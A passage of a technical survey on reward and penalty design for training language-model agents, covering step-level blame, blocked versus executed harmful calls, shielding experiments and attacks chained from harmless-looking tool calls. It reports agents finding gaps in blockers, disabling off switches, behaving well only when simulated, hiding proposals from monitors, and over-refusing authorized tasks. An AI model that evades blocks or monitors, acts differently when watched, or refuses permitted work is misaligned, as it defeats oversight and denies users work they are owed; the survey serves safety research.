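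Penalizing the step that such a judge picks would miss the labeled step about three times out of four in long episodes. The labels are uncertain too. When two people labeled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Annotators disagree less on shorter, more structured tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

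People may also disagree because "decisive" has several meanings. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) predicts the step with the steepest drop in estimated reward. *DeFA* (2026) asks whether a correct alternative was feasible at a step, and whether taking it would have turned failure into success. These definitions point to different calls in the backup case:

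| Definition | Source | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error that the agent never repairs | Zhang and colleagues | Call 2 |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Call 10 |
| Steepest drop in estimated reward | *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* | Call 9 |
| A feasible correction would have prevented the failure, with ties going to the most direct explanation | *DeFA* | Call 9 |
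| First preparation for harm, and first action that causes it | *StepSafe* | Calls 2 and 9 |

For training, labeling both the preparatory step and the harmful action has a clear advantage over blaming only one, because the designer can then penalize both.

### Benchmarks with built-in answers

Researchers can avoid human disagreement over which step to blame by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail. This gives 12,326 failed runs in which the planted error caused the failure.

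But injected errors can leave traces in the wording of a single step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one step at a time, so it cannot compare a step with the rest of the run. It still found the injected error in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found it in 58.8% of the 311.

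In those 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels found at least 99.7% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the audit added plausible reasoning after the error. A designer who used such a judge to place penalties would be penalizing the step where the reasoning stops, which matches the error only because of how the benchmark was made.

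A benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors shows the same weakness. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Results on planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge would trace harm that an agent causes by itself.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, presents the benchmark closest to the backup case. Its more than 1,300 labeled runs include unsafe actions, completed tasks and refusals. Each run has one labeled primary cause, and some unsafe runs also have a chain of contributing steps. The primary cause may be something the agent only read, such as a malicious instruction in a tool's output, in which case the penalty would have to fall on the agent's own steps in the chain.

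### Two calls that do harm only together

Now suppose a backup can repair any faulty migration, so data loss requires both call 2 and call 9. A leave-one-out test, one of the baselines Chen and colleagues provide, removes one component at a time. Removing either call prevents the data loss, so each gets 100% of the blame and the total is 200%.

Changes in predicted harm still add up to the total harm, but how much each step is blamed depends on what the agent usually does next. If 90% of its migrations are faulty, turning off the backups raises the predicted risk from 0 to 90%, and the faulty migration adds only 10 points. If 20% are faulty, turning off the backups adds 20 points and the faulty migration adds 80.

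Some of the methods in Zhang's survey use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the change in outcome from adding a call over every order in which the calls could be added. It would give each call 50 points here. The calculation needs the outcome for every combination of calls, which means four combinations for two calls and 4,096 for twelve.

The uneven split is more useful for training, though an equal one may seem fairer. Turning off backups is more dangerous when the agent usually runs faulty migrations, so training should discourage it more strongly in that case. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fits such cases better than most attribution benchmarks because it allows several failure-inducing steps in one run and requires identifying the ideal action at each.

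### A step that was reasonable when the agent took it

Suppose the agent reads in the documentation that another system copies the database every night, and relies on this when it turns off the backups. In one task out of 20, the nightly copy has failed. Replays of that task would still assign 18 points to call 2, though the agent could not have known about the failure.

If turning off the backups adds no risk in the other 19 tasks, the average blame is 18 / 20 = 0.9 points. That is a fair penalty for relying on the documentation, provided such failures are about as common in the training tasks as in the real world. If the designer selects only tasks in which the nightly copy has failed, the agent will learn not to rely on documentation even when it is accurate. A critic given only the information the agent had would ideally predict the 0.9-point increase every time, with less noise than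 replays of individual tasks.

The feasibility test in *DeFA* offers only partial protection. Leaving the backups on was feasible, so the agent could still be blamed under the test. A judge should also consider what information the agent could have obtained at call 2, including whether it could have checked the nightly copy first. If one quick call would have revealed the failure, some blame is reasonable.

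### Environments that cannot be reset

Zhang proves that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of credit, if everything afterward follows the same rules. This requires restoring the environment as well as the text given to the model. A developer can restore a test database, but can't unsend an email that has reached a customer or restore a live website that has since changed. Even replays that should be identical can differ, so the survey recommends repeating some of them to measure the noise.

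Without restoration, logs may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the agent turns off backups only when the disk is nearly full, the logs don't record disk space, and no logged run loses data. Turning backups off may have prevented a loss, because a backup would have filled the disk and corrupted the database in exactly those runs. Or leaving backups on may have prevented a loss in the other runs. Both explanations fit the logs, so more logs of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

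Critics, judges and matched states can still provide predictions in such environments, but Zhang treats them as proxies until someone checks them against real interventions. A developer could run those checks in a copy of the system that allows resets, then use the tested predictor where resets are impossible. The copy would have to reproduce the conditions that matter, such as full disks.

### Harm after the episode ends

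Suppose the migration works, the agent reports success at call 12, and the backups stay off. Three weeks later a disk fails and the company loses its records. No harm appeared in the training episode, and none would appear in replays that stop at call 12.

The sum of changes in predicted harm can account for delayed harm if the final state is scored by the harm it is likely to lead to. If leaving the backups off creates a 5% chance of losing data over the next year, then $H_{12}$ should be 5%, not 0. Under this rule, an agent that turned the backups on again at call 12 would earn up to 5 points of credit. An agent that planned to do so would also take less blame at call 2.

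A program can check the final state for known hazards, such as disabled backups or files left open to the public. The developer can look for hazards nobody has listed by keeping the simulated environment running after the agent stops, adding simulated disk failures and new users, and seeing what fails.

Reports of harm from real use will still arrive long after the training run. By then the model has usually changed, so old rollouts are a poor basis for updating it directly. But a developer can turn an incident into a new training task or rule, and penalize the next agent that leaves the backups off, even if no disk has failed yet.

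## Should a blocked attempt be penalized like a completed harmful act?

The question of whether to penalize an agent that has done no harm also arises when a permission system blocks its destructive command, such as one to delete a user's files. The files are intact, but the model still tried to delete them, and its next user may not have a permission system.

### Four kinds of attempt

The unchecked deletion from the disk-space example could end in four ways. The last three columns show which outcomes each of three possible rules would penalize.

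| Kind | Example | Penalize harm | Penalize calls that run | Penalize calls issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent writes that it could delete the directory, or asks the user whether it may | No | No | No |
| Blocked | The agent issues the command, and a permission check refuses to run it | No | No | Yes |
| Executed without effect | The command runs, but the directory is already empty | No | Yes | Yes |
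| Executed with harm | The command deletes files the user needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a training sandbox, even a completed harmful act hurts nobody, because the files are copies that the developer resets after the episode. "Harm" there means what the tool call would have done outside the sandbox, so the designer has to decide which cases count as harmful.

The model may write exactly the same tokens in the last three rows, since the outcomes differ only after it finishes writing the call. Penalizing only harm then treats identical choices differently depending on luck.

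When behavior is judged also limits which cases a designer can penalize. A trajectory-level judge that inspects only the final state cannot detect a blocked attempt, because the attempt changed nothing. A check that runs before each call detects the attempt but may not show whether the call would do harm. The rules in *RLVP* check calls this way. The hack rate in *The Verification Horizon* also counts attempts, since it includes shortcuts that didn't lead to a pass.

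### What blocking does to the incentive

Suppose a forbidden act adds $G = 1$ to the reward if it goes through, a block stops a share $b$ = 90% of attempts, and λ = 1.5. An agent that doesn't try gets 0. If only executed acts cost λ, the expected value of an attempt is

$$(1-b)(G-\lambda) = 0.1 \times (1 - 1.5) = -0.05$$

If every attempt costs λ, it is

$$(1-b)\,G - \lambda = 0.1 - 1.5 = -1.4$$

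Without the block, both rules would give −0.5. Under the first rule, the block protects the environment but removes nine-tenths of the training signal against the act. A block that stopped 99% of attempts would leave −0.005. Training would still discourage the act on average, but a small side benefit could reverse that. If each denial message gave the agent information worth 0.06, such as which directories are protected, the agent would gain on average from trying.

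Penalizing only executed acts also makes the penalty rarer. If the agent attempts the act in 10% of rollouts and is blocked in 90% of those, only 1% of rollouts contain an executed act. A GRPO group of eight rollouts then has a 57% chance of including an attempt but only an 8% chance of including an executed act.

If every attempt gets the same penalty, training favors the attempts that get past the block for as long as the agent still makes them. An attempt that goes through gets a total reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a blocked one gets −1.5. Both are worse than not trying, so a fully trained agent should do neither.

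### Blocking in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers faced this choice in games and robotics before language-model agents were common. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games for four and a half hours. When the agent chose an action that would cause a "catastrophe," such as moving its Pong paddle too near the bottom of the screen, the person substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person.

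In Pong and Space Invaders, agents whose catastrophic actions were blocked learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing them.

The blocked agent also kept attempting catastrophes after it had mastered Pong, about once in 80 episodes, and the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues turned learning off and made the agent always choose its most likely action. They attribute the continued attempts to forgetting. Once the agent avoids an act, it no longer receives the penalty, and later updates weaken what it learned. The Pong agent was a small network trained from scratch, so a large language model may forget less, but the result is a reason to keep some tempting tasks in the training mix after violations have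 become rare.

In Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying on purpose and replaying the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and then retraining the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

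The same classifier decided both what to block and what to penalize, so any attempt it missed was neither blocked nor penalized. In the numerical example, such an attempt would receive a reward of +1, and training would reinforce it. A second check that doesn't miss the same attempts, such as an inspection of the final state, would at least catch some of the acts that go through.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) derived a program called a shield from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In one version, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The agent then receives either a punishment for the action it chose or the reward the replacement earned.

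Suppose a robot chooses to go left into a wall, and the shield sends it up toward its goal instead. If the robot receives the replacement's reward, "left" gets the credit for moving up, and the robot may choose it every time. Choosing "left" is harmless while the shield is in place, but the robot will crash if the shield is removed. Punishing "left" should teach the robot to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training whether or not blocked actions are punished. Punishment also had a drawback in one of their grid worlds, where the only agent to find the best route received no punishment.

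In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of Snake with a shield that blocked moves likely to end in a collision, then measured how the agents performed without it. Some agents received no feedback about blocked moves, while others received −100 for each one. The table gives wins in 1,000 games for an agent whose rewards encouraged risky play.

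| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well. Without it, the agent that had received no feedback did worst, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that such agents fail to learn the safety constraint. Wins also depend on skill, but the collision counts showed the same pattern.

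Penalizing blocked moves helped, but the agent that had been free to crash during training still learned more about avoiding crashes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield blocks moves that might lead to a collision some time later, which makes the link between the penalty and the danger harder to learn. Since a crash in Snake does no real harm, and neither does a deletion in a sandbox, this is an argument for letting some forbidden calls run during training and penalizing them, instead of blocking them all.

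Their penalty also had an advantage over GRPO because it applied to every move the shield would have blocked at that point, including moves the agent had not chosen. GRPO can only score calls that the model wrote.

The size of the penalty also matters. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested a filter that changed a simulated drone's unsafe commands to the nearest safe ones. The agent received a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. The scores below measure how closely the drone followed its path, with a maximum of 250.

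| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A developer who tested only with the filter on would choose a penalty weight of 1 and get a drone that can barely follow its path without the filter. A weight of 10 lowers performance by 3.4 points with the filter on but almost entirely removes that dependence. Heavier penalties also led to fewer constraint violations without the filter, though every version still had some.

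### Which action the algorithm learns from

How an agent responds to blocking also depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which the environment executes whatever the agent chooses. Their modified-action version adds a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

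which gives the probability that the environment executes action $a$ in situation $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. A perfect block sets this probability to zero for every forbidden action.

In one test puzzle, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal, unless the agent first disables the off switch.

| Algorithm | Response to overrides | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
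| Q-learning and "virtual" Sarsa | Ignores them | No |
| "Empirical" Sarsa | Accounts for later overrides but not the current one | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Accounts for all of them | Yes |

Q-learning is unaffected by overrides because it learns from the action the environment executed and estimates future reward as if nobody would override the agent's next choice. Evolution strategies keep the policies that earn the most reward, so they favor any behavior that avoids reward-reducing overrides.

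In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the real agent if the simulated one exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw both in simulation and in reality, and the supervisor kept catching it. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, even though it earned less reward, because its failed attempts make the flaw obvious.

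GRPO differs from Q-learning in which action it records. When a permission system blocks a language model's call, the transcript keeps the call as the model wrote it, followed by the denial as tool output. GRPO scores the model's own tokens. Langlois and Everitt note that if an algorithm records the action from before the override, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning will account for it. GRPO resembles this case as long as the block depends only on the call and the history before it.

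GRPO has no built-in tendency to ignore a block. If the penalty applies only to executed acts, the model mostly learns that a forbidden call achieves little in this environment, not that it should avoid making the call. If rewording the command or disabling the permission check raises the reward, training will favor that too.

The comparison fails if the training code silently replaces the model's call with a safe one in the transcript, because the update would then reinforce or discourage text the model did not write. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method related to GRPO, on a small problem with altered actions. It behaved differently from their other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

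### What the agent reads after a denial

A language model can read an explanation of why its action was blocked, whereas an Atari agent learns about a block only through the game and its reward. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks agents' calls against a procedure manual, responds to a blocked call by sending the agent the passage it violated and a suggested alternative.

The wording of a denial affects what the agent does next. *MetaPermit* (2026) reran 70 cases with three kinds of denial. The agent triggered at least one more denial in 56% of cases after an explanation of which condition had failed, compared with 70% after a bare "Tool call denied" and 77% after silence. It completed the user's task in 50% of cases after an explanation, 33% after the bare message and 35% after silence. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), explanations reduced the number of blocked calls across five models from 983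 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and then reissued the call successfully for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Feedback from the guard model in *ToolSafe* cut harmful calls by 65% on average.

None of these effects changes the model's weights. An explanation can improve the rest of the episode, but the next episode starts without it. The reward has to depend on the first forbidden call to make that call less likely.

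The wording of a denial also affects the total penalty when each blocked call is penalized. The smallest model in *LEANGUARD* made about 1.9 attempts at each denied action after bare denials and 1.4 after explained ones. With a penalty of λ per blocked call, the same initial mistake would therefore incur a total penalty of about 1.9λ or 1.4λ, depending on the message. If blocked calls carry no penalty, a helpful explanation makes it easier for the agent to try a command and read the reply than to look up the rules first. The habit of trying commands before checking the rules is dangerous in any environment that runs the command instead of blocking it.

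*MENTOR* can also prevent the attempt by changing token probabilities while the model writes a tool's name and arguments. This may work well in deployment, but if the model never writes the forbidden call during training, there is no attempt to penalize.

### How recent work counts attempts

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) avoids the problem by letting calls run during the rollout. A policy gate then replays them and counts the number, $N$, that it would have denied. The paper defines a reward of success − λ$N$ but does not optimize it directly. One version trains the model to imitate successful rollouts with $N$ = 0, and another trains it to prefer rollouts with $N$ = 0.

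Since nothing blocks the calls, the training signal can include every violation the gate recognizes. However, the agent never encounters a denial, so it gets no practice in responding to one. Penalizing every call the gate would deny would also discourage the agent from doing some of what the user asked. A control version of the training kept every successful rollout, including some with calls that the gate would deny, and in 26 of 71 such cases the call was a write that the task had requested.

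No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same language-model agent twice, once with a penalty for every attempt and once with a penalty only for executed harm. The case for penalizing attempts therefore rests on the arithmetic and on the older experiments with games and drones.

Evaluations also have to decide whether to treat an attempt like a completed act. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 families of four related tasks, each including one task that sounds risky but is authorized and another that sounds routine but requires a forbidden action. The paper formally defines a trajectory as unsafe if it "proposes or executes a forbidden side effect." However, its published safety scores come from a judge that checks only whether the tool calls that ran created a risk. An agent that proposed to send out private data but never issued the call could therefore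 pass the judge despite being unsafe under the definition.

GPT-5.5 passed the safety judge on 99.5% of the routine-sounding forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-sounding authorized ones. Kimi K3 matched its safety score and completed 58.7%. Some of the failures on authorized tasks reflect a lack of skill, but the comparison shows that a model can reach this safety score and still complete about twice as many of them.

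When Yang and colleagues added GuardAgent, a system that checks tool calls, to GPT-5.5, the model's safety score rose to 99.9%, but its completion of authorized tasks fell to 18.2%. A separate model that corrected GPT-5.5's reasoning before each call raised completion to 57.8% and left safety at 99.5%. Much of the excess caution apparently arose before the model issued any call. Penalizing attempts could make this caution worse if the detector reacts to how risky a command looks and ignores whether the user authorized it. Paired tasks like these would be a good way to test for that effect.

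### What a penalty on attempts can discourage

Many command-line tools have a dry-run option that lists the files a command would delete without deleting them. The disk-space rule requires this kind of check, but a detector that matches only the command's name would penalize it, so the detector has to parse the arguments as well.

Asking for permission should not count as attempting a harmful act. But if requests are never penalized, an agent can avoid every penalty by asking about everything. Sha and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent no reward when it needlessly asked to confirm a benign tool call.

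Penalties are harder to set when an agent is honestly testing whether it has access. An agent that needs a log file may not know whether it can read it, and trying to open the file is a normal way to find out. If an attempt that returns "permission denied" is penalized as heavily as an attempt to destroy data, the agent may stop using access it does have. A sensible approach is to base the penalty on what the call would have done if the block had failed. Opening an ordinary log would have been harmless, so the attempt needs little or no penalty, but deleting a directory could have been irreversible, so the agent should have checked its access another way.

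Penalizing proposals could also teach the agent to hide them. If training penalizes the agent for writing in its reasoning that it could delete the directory, the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out that sentence and issuing the same command. The designer would lose a warning without making the agent any safer. It seems better to leave the reasoning unpenalized and use it for monitoring.

These objections apply to a crude penalty, and most can be fixed. Ignoring blocked attempts has a more basic problem, because the trained agent may be safe only while the block is in place, as in the Snake and drone experiments. Real blocks have gaps, and users can turn them off, as they had in most of GPT-5.6's accidental deletions of home directories. An issued call that would have done serious harm should therefore receive some penalty even if a block stopped it.

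### Graded penalties

It need not cost as much as completed harm. If a blocked attempt costs $a$ and an executed one costs λ, the expected value of trying is

$$(1-b)(G-\lambda) - b\,a$$

Setting $a = \lambda - G$ makes this equal to $G - \lambda$ for any block rate. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 for each blocked attempt gives −0.5, the same as with no block. A blocked attempt doesn't need the full penalty of 1.5 to teach the agent the same lesson, because the agent has already missed out on the gain.

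At $a$ = 0.5, however, the agent does equally well whether or not the block stops it. Getting past the block is worse for the agent than being stopped only if λ exceeds $a + G$.

| Penalty if blocked | Penalty if executed | Result if blocked | Result if executed | Average at 90% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
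| 1 | 2.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.05 |

The penalties in the last row strongly discourage attempts without rewarding the agent for beating the block. A designer rarely knows $G$ for each task, but when success is worth 1 and failure 0, $G$ cannot exceed 1, so it is always enough for the penalty for executed harm to exceed the penalty for a blocked attempt by more than 1. This assumes the designer can detect executed harm independently of the block.

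### Credit for stopping after a denial

The agent's next step after a denial is better evidence of its behavior than the first attempt, because it has now read the rule. Repeating the blocked call deserves a larger penalty than making it once, and hiding a blocked deletion inside a script to get past the check deserves an even larger one. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, penalizes repetition by multiplying the reward by 1, 0.5 or 0, and the factor reaches 0 at four identical calls.

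That reward gives no credit for stopping when a task cannot be completed, so the paper does not claim that its agents learned to stop from the reward. A designer could add such a credit, but it has to be smaller than the penalty for the attempt, or the agent could increase its total reward by provoking denials. With a penalty of 0.5 for the blocked call and a credit of 0.3 for stopping and reporting it, the total is −0.2, which is better than the agent would get by trying again but worse than if it had never tried.

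The agent also has to stop often enough for training to reinforce stopping. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) addresses this problem in reasoning tasks without tools. Its reward ranked a refusal above a futile attempt, but the model refused too rarely to learn from its own refusals. The paper turned each failed attempt into an example of refusing and added it to the training batch alongside the original. For an agent, the equivalent would be to cut a transcript just after the denial and add an honest report that the task cannot continue.

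Telling an agent that it may stop does not reliably replace training. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks in which some steps should not go ahead because a prerequisite had failed. Even with explicit permission to stop, 12 of 13 agents made the right choice in fewer than half of those cases. Permission raised the score of one model, Astra, from 2.3 to 10.0 out of 16 on matched decisions, but it also made agents stop when they should have continued.

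A credit for stopping could cause the same problem if it is too large. With a credit of 0.3 and a reward of 1 for finishing, an agent that still has a permitted route gains by giving up only if its chance of finishing is below 30%. With a credit of 0.8, it would gain by giving up on tasks it could complete 75% of the time.

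## What if every call is harmless and only the sequence does harm?

Penalizing a blocked call for the harm it would have done does not work for harmful sequences in which no single call is harmful. Suppose a company lets its agent read the customer list, compress files and email people outside the company, because ordinary work requires all three. If the agent reads the list, compresses it and emails the archive to an outsider, it has leaked the data, even though the company allows each call.

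### Why judging calls one at a time fails

Let $c(a)$ be the penalty for call $a$ from a judge that sees only that call, and compare three episodes:

| Episode | Calls | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly backup | read list, compress | $c(\text{read}) + c(\text{compress})$ |
| Reply to a supplier | send email | $c(\text{send})$ |
| Leak | read list, compress, send email | $c(\text{read}) + c(\text{compress}) + c(\text{send})$ |

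The leak's total penalty equals the sum of the penalties for the two harmless episodes. If the harmless episodes receive no penalty, neither does the leak. If the designer raises the penalties until the leak's total is λ, the penalties for the two harmless episodes also add up to λ, so at least one of them is λ/2 or more. A more accurate judge of single calls would not change this.

A call's arguments sometimes reveal the leak, for example when the attachment is called customers.zip. But if an attachment is called archive.zip, only the earlier calls show what is in it.

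The penalty therefore has to be a function $c(h_t, a_t)$ of both the call $a_t$ and the history $h_t$ before it. The rule in the disk-space example already has this form, because deleting a directory breaks it only if the agent hasn't checked the contents. The judge misses harmful sequences because it sees each call without the history. A step-level penalty can depend on the entire history and still apply to the tokens of one call.

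Rules that ignore earlier calls have the advantage of being exact. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which measures how often models attempt forbidden tool calls, checks each call in isolation and acknowledges that this misses harmful sequences of harmless calls. It says that a language model acting as judge could assess whole sequences, but would add noise to otherwise deterministic scores.

### Attacks made of harmless-looking calls

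In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 test cases in which a malicious user leads an agent through two to six tool calls. Every call looks harmless until the last one. In one case, a series of routine storage requests destroys the only copy of an important document. Across eight models, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first try at the final step. By the third try, the success rate was 91.2% overall and above 90% for every model except Magistral-Small, which sometimes lacked the skill to carry out the request.

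These figures overstate how much the sequence contributes. On a subset of 390 cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, but a single request for the final step, with no earlier calls, succeeded 72.8% of the time, so the harmless-looking history accounts for about 22 percentage points. The attack also wrote the early calls into the agent's history instead of persuading the agent to make them, so the results measure only whether agents take the last step.

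In the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the tools and data. A smaller test used real file and browser tools, and the attacker had to discover the data through the agent. In that test, attacks with a prepared sequence succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for improvised ones.

Li and colleagues tried several defenses, all of them instructions added to the agent's prompt. The table gives the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1.

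| Defense | First try | Third try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarize what the user's requests add up to | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Both the instruction to summarize the requests and the instruction to weigh harms and benefits told the agent to consider the whole conversation. Access to the history is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, at least when the user is trying to mislead the same model that judges the sequence. Li and colleagues did not test a separate monitor that reads the full sequence.

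*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar attack success rates on a broader benchmark of 644 cases in 28 environments. The benchmark covers five kinds of drawn-out attack, including tool chaining, which adapts the method from *STAC*. Tool chaining's success rate ranged from 73.3% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 96.3% against Qwen-3. The Claude model was much better at resisting a user who tried to talk it into the whole harmful task, which worked 27.2% of the time. Its training had apparently made it better at recognizing a harmful goal than at noticing when a combination of calls would do harm.

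Two simple defenses weakened tool chaining but didn't stop it. Averaged over the six models, a safety reminder in the prompt cut its success rate from 91% to 72%, and Llama Guard, a classifier that screens prompts, cut it to 54%. Llama Guard's effect is surprising because each request in a chain is supposed to be harmless. It barely reduced the success rate of open persuasion, from 56% to 53%, so the requests in the chains must often have contained something that a prompt classifier could detect. Some of these attacks may be easier to catch one request at a time than their design suggests.

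Both benchmarks show that agents readily complete harmful sequences for a malicious user. They don't measure how often an agent produces one on its own during an ordinary task, which is the more relevant risk for choosing a training penalty. The models they tested are also no longer the strongest available.

### A judge with one bit of memory

The simplest repair is a program that remembers whether the agent has read private data. Call this memory $m_t$. It starts each episode at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads the customer list. The penalty is then

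$$c(m_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } m_t = 1 \text{ and } a_t \text{ sends something outside the company} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the leak, the program works as follows:

| Call | Memory before | Penalty | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer list | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compress it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Email the archive to an outsider | 1 | λ | 1 |

The weekly backup incurs no penalty because it never sends anything, and the reply to the supplier incurs none because the memory is still 0. The penalty now separates the three episodes, which no choice of $c(a)$ could do.

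This restores the step-level penalty because one bit captures everything that matters about the history. The violation again belongs to a particular call, so the penalty can apply to that call's tokens while reading and compressing keep their credit. The model can learn which sends are penalized because its context includes the earlier read. If the software around the model has dropped the read from the context, the model can't distinguish sends penalized by λ from sends with no penalty.

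One bit is crude, though. After reading the customer list, an agent that emails a lunch order to a caterer would also lose λ. A finer tracker attaches the label "private" to files instead of the episode and copies the label whenever the agent makes a new file from a labeled one. The two designs fail in different ways:

| What the agent does | One bit per episode | Label on each file |
|---|---|---|
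| Reads the list, emails the compressed copy outside | flags it | flags it |
| Reads the list, emails a lunch order outside | false alarm | allows it |
| Reads the list, types the names into an outside email | flags it | misses it |
| Reads customer names in an unlabeled chat log, emails them outside | misses it | misses it |

File labels miss the third case because the model reads the data and writes it out again as new text. A designer could use file labels for attachments and the one-bit rule for text that the model writes, but would have to accept some false alarms.

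*ToolGuardian* (2026) applies the same idea to a database tool and a tool for updating projects on GitHub. It admits both tools because neither can read sensitive records and also send data out. When an agent reads a record and then tries to update a project, ToolGuardian denies the update, because that order would let sensitive data flow to an outside service. The rule refers to what tools can do rather than to their names, which avoids having to list sequences one by one when 50 tools can form 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples.

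### Rules that nobody wrote down

Neither tracker reacted to the chat log in the last row because nobody had labeled it as private. Any tracker of this kind depends on such labels. Someone also has to specify which destinations are outside the company and which combinations do harm. Some harm builds up gradually, as when an agent approves ten refunds that are each just below the limit for human review. A tracker can catch this only if someone thought to add a running total.

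A designer could instead write down what a task should need and flag everything else. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) checks calls against such a plan, which can catch combinations that nobody anticipated. But the method flagged at least one call in 40.8% of harmless tasks, and letting a second model override flags reduced that share only to 34.2%. Many of the overridden flags concerned simple lookups, such as opening a web page. The second model never cleared the first harmful call in an attack.

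Used as a training signal, flags this frequent would teach the agent to avoid any step that wasn't in the plan, including useful ones. An any-violation penalty would subtract the full λ from the reward for about a third of harmless episodes.

### Learned judges that read the history

A trained judge could in principle recognize a dangerous combination of calls that no rule covers. TS-Guard and StepGuard, both from 2026, assess the current call together with everything that came before it.

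*ToolSafe* trained TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter judge, with GRPO on 2,193 labeled steps. TS-Guard classifies each step by whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe. Each answer counts for a third of the reward. TS-Guard's accuracy was 84.8%, 95.0% and 91.7% on steps from three agent benchmarks.

On the last of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of unsafe steps and wrongly flagged about 7% of safe ones. GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe steps, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

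Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard, a judge with 4 billion parameters, on 7,000 synthetic examples. A language model writes an episode with one unsafe step, then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses and one where it notices the risk and finds a safe way to carry on. A separate harmless episode uses the same tools, so that the judge doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

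StepGuard's average accuracy on single steps was 84.8%, barely above TS-Guard's 84.0% on the same tests. The gap was larger on 100 complete episodes checked by hand, where StepGuard was right 82% of the time and TS-Guard 56%. In one set of tests, StepGuard caught 86.4% of unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe ones. When it guarded an agent on the AgentHarm benchmark, the completion rate fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

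None of these averages measures how well the judges detect harm that comes only from a sequence of harmless calls. TS-Guard's training data covers malicious requests, planted instructions, harmful tools and risky arguments. In most of these cases, the history helps because it contains the malicious text, not because it shows harmless calls adding up to harm.

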